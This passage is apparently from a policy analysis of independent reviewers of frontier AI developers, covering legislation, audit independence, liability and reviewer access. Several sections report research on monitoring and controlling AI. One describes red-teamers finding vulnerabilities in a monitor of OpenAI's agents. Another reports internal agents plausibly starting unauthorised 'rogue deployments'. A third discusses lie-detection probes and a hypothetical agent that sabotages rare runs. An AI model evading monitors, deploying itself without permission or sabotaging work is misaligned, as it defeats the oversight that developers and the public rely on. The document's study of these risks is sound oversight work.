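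The consequences are less clear when a danger is not imminent. Halden could reply on December 15 that it intends to change nothing. The IVO would then write a damning opinion, but section 5 does not expressly require developers to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but it is unclear whether the developer or the IVO would have to take the corrective action. Unless the regulations bind developers, Halden might face nothing worse than bad publicity over a serious risk that isn't imminent.

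### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO has to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. The most natural reading is a comparison of expected values, in which a model passes if

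B > p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

Here B is the expected benefit, each p is the probability of one kind of catastrophe, and each L is the loss if it happens.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits a year, and the only catastrophe to consider is an engineered disease that kills 100,000 people. At $10 million per life, a round number close to the figures American agencies use, those deaths amount to a $1 trillion loss. The model passes if the chance of the disease is below 2% a year. An IVO applying the definition would therefore have to accept a 1% annual chance of 100,000 deaths.

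With this calculation, the IVO doesn't need an exact probability, only a reason to think that it is above or below 2%, which good tests might provide. But if the reviewer also considers the possibility that the model escapes control and kills all 8 billion people, the same arithmetic puts that loss at $80 quadrillion. The model then fails if the chance is more than about one in 4 million a year. No existing test could show that a risk is that small, so whether the model passes depends almost entirely on whether the reviewer treats human extinction as a real possibility.

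The definition also doesn't specify whether benefits include the developer's own profits, or whether to compare the model with no model or with the next best one. If a rival already sells something nearly as good, the new model might add only $0.5 billion in benefits, and the highest acceptable chance of the disease would fall from one in 50 to one in 2,000. To be consistent, a reviewer would also have to subtract the risk that the rival's model already poses.

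The comparison also counts all of the model's benefits but only its catastrophic risks, so it leaves out ordinary fraud and accidents. And the test doesn't require cheap precautions. A $5 million filter that cut the chance of the disease from 0.5% to 0.05% would reduce the expected loss by $4.5 billion a year, yet the model passes without it. British workplace safety law, by contrast, generally requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

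#### Who sets the weights

Under the bill, an organisation that applies for an IVO licence must submit a plan with the metrics and methods it will use, and the Under Secretary must find the plan adequate before licensing it. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments. The bill doesn't assign a value to a life or a probability to any disaster, so in practice the IVOs would propose these weights and the government would approve them, unless the regulations fixed them for everyone.

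Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, argues that this flexibility lets competing IVOs improve their methods under one public standard, so that Congress doesn't fix a single way of testing in law. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly praises the bill for leaving out detailed technical standards. This argument is good for testing methods, which change quickly, but weaker for the value of a life or the treatment of extinction, because two IVOs that disagree about those are applying different standards. Fathom and King both describe the standard in terms of reducing catastrophic risk, and neither mentions the benefits that the bill would have reviewers weigh against that risk.

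The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that developers would do their own cost-benefit analysis when deciding on a release, even though they have strong incentives to release risky systems. The IVO partly addresses this objection because it can reject a very large developer's reasoning. But the developer can release a model without the IVO's approval, and smaller developers would have no IVO.

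### The evaluator in Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has proposed a different job for reviewers. In October 2026 Politico reported that the company had privately shown lawmakers a draft bill under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically evaluate each developer and its frontier models. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a company spokesperson said the draft reflected its June policy framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early, private draft, so the June framework is the best public guide to what evaluators would do.

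Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers publish a risk report at least every six months and certify each year that they have followed their own safety framework. An outside evaluator would examine the models, gather information about safeguards and form its own view of four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would then publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, including any disagreement with the developer about how large the risks are.

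This evaluator would only have to estimate the risk, not weigh it against the benefits. A government agency could act if the risk was "significant" even with the safeguards in place. That separates a technical question from a political one, which suits evaluators who know a lot about models but have no special authority on how much danger the public should accept. Somebody still has to decide what counts as significant, because the document doesn't define it.

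The draft bill appears to set a high bar for intervention. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act, and only through a federal judge. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it and, according to CNA, that period starts when the assessment ends. If that is the wording, an evaluator who found the danger in the second week of a six-week assessment could wait a month before reporting it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the period would start when the IVO reached its conclusion. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

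### How much confidence a review can give

Reviewers answering the same question can reach conclusions of very different reliability, depending on how long they spend and how much they take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make these differences clear. The levels range from the lowest, where the auditor largely believes what the company states, to the highest, where the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat.

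| Level | Typical length | What reviewers get | What they can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Remote access to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
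| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to several systems; samples of logs; decision records; interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, processes and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
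| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are very uncertain, but the sums are small for the companies concerned. A developer that only just qualifies as very large under the FRONTIER Act has spent an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a $5 million review would add about 0.15%.

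Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act mentions assurance levels, so matching their audits to the scale takes some judgement. The Illinois audit compares a company's written rules with its actual practice, which is AAL-2 work, but it doesn't require tests of the model, which even an AAL-1 review includes. The audit under section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act doesn't require these tests either, though the bill expressly gives the auditor access to staff and systems.

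The evaluator described in Anthropic's policy document would be at about AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 if it looked closely at safeguards. Its duty closely resembles METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to AAL-3. The IVO would work continuously, cover internal models and have access to whatever information it reasonably needed. But AAL-3 also requires monitoring that can reveal undisclosed training runs, and funding that doesn't come from the company under review. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of that year, given investment. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027, and AAL-4 by late 2027, if substantial investment began soon.

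Others doubt that reviewers are ready even for a less demanding job. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, argues that the proposal's third-party audits depend on methods that don't yet exist. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* makes a similar complaint about Illinois, which tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards although AI auditing has no established profession to write them. Illinois auditors at least have until 2028, and checking whether a company kept its promises is familiar work.

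An IVO would face a harder problem, because its lead assessor would have to sign a statement that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. An assessor using AAL-2 methods could sign in good faith and still have missed a training run that the company had hidden.

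## What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer who depends on the developer may sign a favourable report for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Lawmakers who want to prevent this have to settle four questions:

- Who picks the reviewer?
- Who pays?
- Who can dismiss or punish the reviewer?
- Who answers for a bad review?

Suppose Halden hires Marlow, a hypothetical reviewer, for $5 million a year and must pay the full fee whatever Marlow concludes. Marlow hopes to keep the contract for another four years, worth $20 million, and thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing it from 10% to 50%. A harsh report would therefore cost Marlow about $8 million in expected income. Marlow would stand to lose just as much if the government paid the fee from a public fund but Halden still chose its reviewer. The pressure to soften the report goes away only if someone other than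 Halden decides who will review it next year.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence about these incentives comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the regulator. It licensed the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, which they described in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

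- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. The true share was 59%, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people. Pollution from plants under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old ones, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

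The four changes were made together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. In the experiment, licensing didn't keep auditors honest while plants could choose and pay them. This probably applies to AI too, because Marlow faces the same temptation.

Repeat measurements would be harder to use in AI testing. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, so a large gap suggests that one of them is lying. But two honest AI testers can get very different results, as Halden's staff and the more determined direct testers did when they asked about biological weapons. A bonus for agreement would reward the second team for making as little effort as the first. An opinion on whether a framework is adequate also can't be checked against a true measurement.

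There are also far fewer frontier developers than factories. A regulator couldn't learn much from a random sample of five companies, but it could afford to have a second team check every review. The drop in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, so polluters had a reason to clean up once auditors told the truth. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could suspend a model only over an imminent catastrophic risk, so honest reviews might change developers' behaviour less.

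### Choosing and paying reviewers in American law

American legislators have mostly kept the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The U.S. House of Representatives bill lets the developer choose and pay the auditor for its yearly compliance audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not let the results affect whether or how much it pays. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year if it dislikes the results, which is the risk that worried Marlow. Illinois also has the developer hire its auditor each year.

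A very large developer would also choose its IVO, but only from organisations that the Under Secretary had licensed. The bill doesn't specify who pays the IVO or repeat the ban on payment by results. The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest, and must require IVOs to report their funding sources and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders.

To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, not only of the company it reviews. Suppose Marlow has never worked for Halden but earns 80% of its income by advising Halden's rival Osier. Marlow could fail the industry test even if it passed a test of independence from Halden. Read strictly, the industry test could disqualify every working IVO, because developers would presumably be paying for the reviews. The regulations would have to distinguish review fees from other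 income.

#### California's two laws

California has started to regulate AI reviewers, though reviews remain optional. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a state designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that depend on the results. The agency must also consider whether an IVO's operations and management are independent of that company. A designated IVO must report every year on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence.

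The law doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, and those that do can choose which one. Developers will also help shape the criteria, because the agency's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. These engineers all have reason to want lenient reviewers, even though their companies compete. But criteria that no developer had seen might require tests that can't be done.

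AB 1405 goes further by prohibiting anyone not on the register from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for the law. CIO Dive adds that the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, put the cost at $5 million to $10 million a year and described a way for the public to report misconduct by auditors.

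The number of reviewers who must register depends on how "audit" is defined. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. If the register uses the same definition, a firm that checks whether Halden followed its framework would have to register, while a nonprofit that only tests whether Halden's model can design a pathogen would not.

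### What evaluators ask for

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on evaluators who work inside developers. The letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), comes from a group of twelve research organisations. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. They ask for five things:

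- **Independence.** No frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment or reward depend on its findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and disclose its conflicts of interest.
- **Several evaluators.** Each developer should bring in more than one organisation, with different views and expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
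- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with limited redactions, and speak directly to the developer's board.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from vindictive lawsuits and confidence that their funding will survive an unflattering report.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what the developer's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

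The demand for secure funding addresses Marlow's problem more directly than any of the American laws does, but the letter doesn't specify who should provide the money. One option is to copy Gujarat and pay reviewers from a common fund. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to pay fees that fund a federal register of developers, and Congress could use a similar fee for reviews. If five developers each paid $5 million a year, a public body could spend the resulting $25 million on reviewers it chose itself.

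Many of the letter's signatories have an interest in the outcome. They include the heads of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and of Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs. Demand for evaluators would grow if developers adopted the letter's terms, although that doesn't make the terms wrong.

### Three reviewers who are hard to classify

#### The nonprofit that takes no fee

The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents took no fee but accepted free computing credits from the company. The credits were a tool for the work if the researchers could spend them only on the investigation, but closer to a gift if they could keep them for their own research.

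The need for invitations probably mattered more, because the researchers say it affected some of their drafting. A nonprofit that refuses all money from developers can still need their goodwill to do its work. A legal right of access would largely remove that need, since a developer could no longer punish a harsh report by refusing further access.

#### The consultancy with other business

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to Accenture. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train to use Anthropic's Claude models and help clients adopt them. Accenture would therefore lose business if Faculty found that Claude was unsafe. Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year, though, so it could lose Anthropic as a client without much trouble, unlike a small evaluator with two or three contracts.

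Accounting had the same problem. In 2000 the auditor Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress listed consulting services that auditors can't sell to the public companies they audit. The FRONTIER Act has no such list, and it doesn't define "financial interest". In financial auditing, that term usually refers to investments and loans, so a court might decide that a $50 million consulting contract doesn't count.

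A reviewer can also have an interest in being bought by the company it reviews. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. According to thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi concludes that its role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may do that work very well, but a regulator shouldn't count it as an outside check.

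#### The former employee

Former employees know which records exist and which colleagues to ask, but they may also own shares in the company, want their old job back or hold a grudge. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which Mikita Balesni wrote with Korbak and Wang, he helped to found the evaluator Apollo Research in 2023 and later worked on alignment evaluations at OpenAI, which dismissed him in October 2026. Apollo is now assessing OpenAI. If it rehired Balesni for that project, he could be reviewing tests he had helped to run at the company that fired him. Selling any OpenAI shares he had would solve neither problem.

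Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. These periods exclude qualified reviewers, which is a serious drawback when experts are scarce. If 200 people were qualified to review frontier models and 150 of them had worked for one of five developers in the past two years, 30 at each, a two-year ban on all reviewing would leave 50 reviewers. A two-year ban on reviewing only one's former employer would leave 170 for each developer, but it wouldn't stop people from being unfair to their former employer's competitors.

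The existing rules give different answers for the three reviewers:

| Reviewer | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | California SB 813 | AI Evaluator Forum letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit with free credits | Probably allowed if the credits don't depend on the results | Probably allowed on the same condition | Allowed on the same condition; must disclose conflicts |
| Consultancy that also sells to the developer | Unclear, because "financial interest" has no definition | Agency must consider whether the relationship affects its judgment | Not allowed if the other business is significant |
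| Organisation that employs a former employee of the developer | Allowed; report must describe staff conflicts | Allowed if the IVO identifies and manages the conflict | Allowed; must disclose and reduce conflicts |

### Dismissal and loss of a licence

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that dislikes its compliance auditor could hire a different one the following year. The bill doesn't restrict dismissing an IVO either, though the regulations might. When an American public company changes its financial auditor, it generally has to announce the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with the former auditor. A similar rule would let the public see if Halden had gone through three reviewers in two years. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

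The Under Secretary could take away an IVO's licence, and in some cases would have to. The grounds include a misleading plan, loss of independence, obsolete methods and failure to meet its duties under the bill. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to achieve acceptable risk mitigation. To keep it, the IVO would have to show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the model failed because the developer did not act.

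This gives IVOs a reason to be strict, which partly offsets the developer's power to choose. It may also encourage them to recommend too many corrective actions. If Marlow lists 300, one will probably cover whatever later goes wrong, but Halden will have trouble telling which five matter.

Hindsight could also make a correct approval look like a mistake. The bill's test weighs benefits against risks, so an IVO could correctly approve a model with a 1% yearly chance of a disaster. If the disaster happened, an Under Secretary facing an angry Congress might conclude that the IVO should not have approved the model.

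A regulator may also hesitate to revoke a reviewer's licence, its strongest penalty, when there are few reviewers. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large accounting firms. In 2005 the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution of one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, and contemporary reports attributed this partly to the fear of leaving only three. If the government had licensed only three IVOs, revoking one licence could leave several developers without a reviewer for months. Smaller penalties would help, but the bill sets fines only for developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors, to inspect reviewers' work and identify bad reviewers before a disaster happens.

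### Who answers for a bad review

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assess. An injured person, or the family of someone who died, could sue only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The plaintiff couldn't demand the IVO's internal documents before the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. That definition requires an intentional act for a wrongful purpose, so an IVO that skipped half its tests out of laziness would not be liable.

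The exception covers only death and serious physical injury. Suppose Halden bribes Marlow to approve a model that then wipes $3 billion worth of data from other companies' computers without hurting anyone. Those companies couldn't sue Marlow, but prosecutors could still charge it with fraud.

The argument for immunity is that nobody would take the job without it. If a reviewer could owe $1 trillion after a pandemic, a one in 100,000 chance each year of losing such a case would mean an expected cost of $10 million a year, twice the fee in Marlow's contract. A small nonprofit couldn't buy insurance against a $1 trillion judgment, and a large firm would refuse to risk its other business. Bankruptcy would limit what victims could collect anyway.

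This justifies a limit on liability better than near-complete immunity. Congress could cap damages at, say, ten times the fees from the review. Marlow would then risk $50 million if it was careless, which would worry its managers but still be insurable. Brundage and colleagues also favour legal protection, but only for auditors who follow established best practices, and they warn against leaving a gap in liability.

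The bill gives compliance auditors no such immunity, although their job is easier. SB 813 doesn't protect IVOs from lawsuits either. In a case about harm from an AI system, it allows a court to consider that an audit took place but not to treat this as conclusive.

### The reviewers available in 2026

Most people who could do this work are employed by the companies that need reviewing. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would change this by creating a profession of engineers, auditors and eventually insurers outside the developers. For now, developers rely on a few small organisations, mainly METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. METR says it accepts no funding from frontier developers.

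Under OpenAI's November agreements, Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and both sides plan about eight more weeks in early 2027. An IVO would have to assess a developer continuously. If that took 20 specialists per developer, which is only a guess, five very large developers would occupy 100 people all year.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who considers money the main obstacle because evaluators lack a viable business model. Donors can lose interest, developers can take their contracts elsewhere, and governments can cut budgets. A reviewer funded by all three would depend less on any one of them.

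Large contractors could supply more people. Booz Allen, which does a lot of defence work, already evaluates AI systems for clients. But its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Axios that many evaluations focus on performance and don't check how often a model creates security flaws in software. The FRONTIER Act would require a compliance auditor to have employed or contracted experts in frontier model safety. This would keep out firms that know only accounting, but would make it harder for newcomers to relieve the shortage. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

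### Whether evaluators belong to one circle

Critics argue that many evaluators are too close to the developers and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI disasters. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives see existing groups as too closely tied to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also left for METR that month.

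*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the charge. Bak-Coleman traces connections among the organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum and describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and previously worked at OpenAI, at a Georgetown University research centre with effective altruist funding, and at a philanthropy linked to the movement. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the charities that supported the industry's environmental inspectors.

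He judges evaluators by METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's individual conduct, and that evaluators need public trust as well as actual independence.

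Companies and safety officials reply that AI research has always been a small community, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to evaluate its models. This explains why reviewers have ties to developers, but doesn't show that those ties are harmless.

Critics accuse evaluators of two biases that would lead to opposite errors. Evaluators who want to please friends and future employers would go easy on developers, while those who believe AI may destroy humanity would exaggerate its dangers. An evaluator with both biases wouldn't necessarily be accurate, because it might write alarming reports about AI in general while going easy on the company it was reviewing. The Hugging Face investigation counts somewhat against the charge of leniency, since it included embarrassing findings that OpenAI had left out of its own report. It can't settle whether evaluators are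 alarmist, because the break-in really happened.

Using several evaluators with different views, as the AI Evaluator Forum calls for, would help to test both accusations. A developer could give the same records to METR and to a team from a defence contractor with no links to effective altruism, and have each write its conclusions before seeing the other's. The letter's supporters are more varied than the charge suggests. Narayanan has argued that AI is a normal technology whose dangers are often overstated, and another signatory, Joy Buolamwini, is best known for exposing racial and gender bias in facial recognition. But most signatories don't inspect frontier models professionally, and the organisations that do are still few and closely connected.

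## What reviewers are allowed to see

Even a reviewer with no ties to a developer depends on it for evidence. Suppose Halden makes four claims about a new model:

- The chatbot built on it refuses to help anyone make a nerve agent.
- The model wouldn't know how to help even without its safeguards.
- The model isn't hiding any knowledge from its testers.
- Halden's staff established all this before the release.

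To check them all, Marlow, the hypothetical reviewer from the previous section, would need four kinds of access.

| Access | What a reviewer can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the released product | Whether the public can get dangerous help from it now | Whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocks it; models that only staff use |
| Querying versions without safeguards | What the model can do if someone removes or evades the safeguards | Whether the model is holding back; whether the company uses this same version |
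| Inspecting weights and internal activity | Whether brief retraining brings out hidden abilities; whether the internal activity fits the answers | How the company tested the model, and what it knew |
| Reading records and interviewing staff | Whether the tests took place as described; who saw the results and what they decided | How the model would do in new tests; anything that nobody wrote down or will talk about |

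A model's weights are the billions of numbers it acquires in training. Its internal activity consists of the numbers it computes while processing a particular text.

A reviewer can have one kind of access without the others. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in read transcripts from OpenAI's main research model but could not question the model itself. Anyone with a ChatGPT account can question a model but has no access to OpenAI's internal transcripts.

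Reviewers cannot see some safeguards from outside a company. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found new vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It concluded that such agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which they operate without the company's permission, but could not have made these deployments very hard to stop.

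In their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper of MIT and colleagues made an early case that reviewers need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs. They argued that a reviewer with the model's weights can calculate which changes to a question would most affect the answer instead of guessing, and can retrain the model to expose what it has learned to suppress. They also wanted reviewers to see training data, documentation and the company's own test results. To limit leaks, developers could let reviewers work through a controlled interface or in a secure room.

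### How much access is enough

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far reviewers could make up for limited access with more testing. They trained a small neural network, which they call a probe, to carry out an audit, and varied three resources:

- ℓ, the access: only the model's output, or also some of the layers of calculation behind it;
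- n, the data: the number of queries or transcripts;
- p, the computing power, which they measured by the size of the probe.

They recorded the probe's best score, P(ℓ, n, p), for each combination. Two combinations with the same score are interchangeable for that audit. If an auditor with little access to the model and 3,000 transcripts scored as well as one with full access and 100, the developer could keep the model closed and hand over more transcripts.

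Access to the internal layers made little difference in a fairness audit. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that answer yes or no) and had the probe estimate the gap between each one's average answers for two groups. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because the gap is calculated from the outputs alone.

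Access mattered much more for catching a developer that cheats. In this test, the developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. The score was the chance that the probe would rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it had. Adding the raw number behind each answer and the classifier's internal layers together raised the score by about 0.19.

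The third audit looked for lies by four publicly available language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The scores, on the same scale, were roughly these:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Having thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for lacking access to a layer, except with Mistral, one of the four models. Access to further layers typically added 0.01 or less. If frontier models behave similarly, a developer could let a reviewer read one layer and keep the rest of the model secret.

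That condition is far from certain. The probes were trained on lies that the models had been instructed to tell. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on those lies to 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, where a model changed its answer under pressure, the scores for two models were no better than chance, and more access made them slightly worse. Real reviewers don't know in advance which kind of lie to look for. The classifiers also had only five inputs each, and a better method than the probe might do more with the same resources.

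None of the three audits looked for rare, dangerous behaviour, where the result can depend on the amount of testing. Suppose Halden's agent sabotages its work in one of every 10,000 runs. A reviewer who can do only 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of seeing the sabotage, while one who can do 30,000 has a 95% chance. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit.

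### The two access clauses of the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers access but doesn't specify a number of tests or a computing budget. Both its compliance auditors and its IVOs would get timely access to records, staff, systems and any other information "reasonably necessary" for their work. An IVO judging whether Halden's safeguards are adequate could argue that it needs the weights, but an auditor checking whether three executives signed a form could not.

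The bill differs more sharply on what developers may do to protect their secrets:

| | Compliance auditor, section 4(c)(1) | IVO, section 5(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Security rules | May include limits on taking notes, copying and keeping material, and a requirement to work on the developer's premises | Must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" |
| Purposes | Protecting trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety | Protecting trade secrets and confidential business information |
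| Limits on access | Report must describe the information reviewed, but has no express duty to list limits | Report must describe any material limit |
| Who keeps the evidence | Developer keeps the full report | Developer and IVO both keep the report and supporting material for at least five years |

Suppose Marlow is Halden's compliance auditor and spends three weeks reading 600 security alerts in a locked room without taking notes. It must then certify, largely from memory, whether Halden substantially complied with its framework, and explain any deviations. If a disaster follows and investigators ask whether Marlow saw a particular alert, only Halden will have the records. In the United States, auditors of public companies must keep their working papers for seven years, partly so others can check what they relied on.

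Halden could reply that it has no reason to go that far, because an auditor who can't work properly may refuse to sign. The bill also requires auditors to follow generally accepted practices, which surely include taking notes. But the same clause lets the developer restrict note-taking, and it's unclear from the text which rule prevails.

"Narrowly tailored" is a term from constitutional law for a restriction that goes little or no further than its purpose requires. A rule against copying Halden's weights would easily meet that standard, while a ban on all notes about safety incidents probably wouldn't. An IVO could refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could seek a court order and a fine of up to $1 million a day. But litigation can take longer than the six months between an IVO's reports, so the IVO might accept a dubious rule and mention it in the report so that readers at least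 know about the limit.

The bill gives compliance auditors less protection than IVOs, and the reason is unclear. Auditors need to see fewer secrets to do their job, so a developer has less reason to restrict them.

### The fear of leaks

Developers worry that reviewers will take their methods to competitors. Reuters reported in October that this fear affected Anthropic's and OpenAI's negotiations with evaluators who would work inside the companies. Suppose a reviewer from Marlow learns at Halden how to train a model with 10% less computing power and mentions it at Osier, a competitor that spends $3 billion a year on training. Osier would save $300 million a year. Halden could sue for breach of confidentiality, but it would have to prove where Osier got the idea, and Marlow probably couldn't pay damages of that size. METR, which evaluates AI models, announced in August that it had raised commitments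 of about $71 million in six months, less than a quarter of Osier's annual savings in this example.

Hackers may also find it easier to attack a reviewer than a developer. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists precautions such as restricting most services to approved devices and letting researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to see.

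Developers already run a similar risk with their own staff. California law voids almost all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the engineer who invented Halden's method could leave for Osier right away. Developers can answer that they can't stop employees from leaving, but they can choose which reviewers to invite. A reviewer might also go back and forth between rivals for years, while an engineer leaves only once.

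One of Reuters' unnamed sources described two measures under discussion. Company employees would watch the reviewers work, and evaluators embedded at one developer could not work at another at the same time.

Observers would make documents harder to copy, but they would also make staff less candid. An engineer who thinks Halden cut a test short is unlikely to tell Marlow while a colleague from the legal department listens. Observers would also learn which files interest the reviewers, which gives managers time to prepare an explanation. Halden could reduce these problems by logging which documents Marlow opens and letting it conduct interviews alone.

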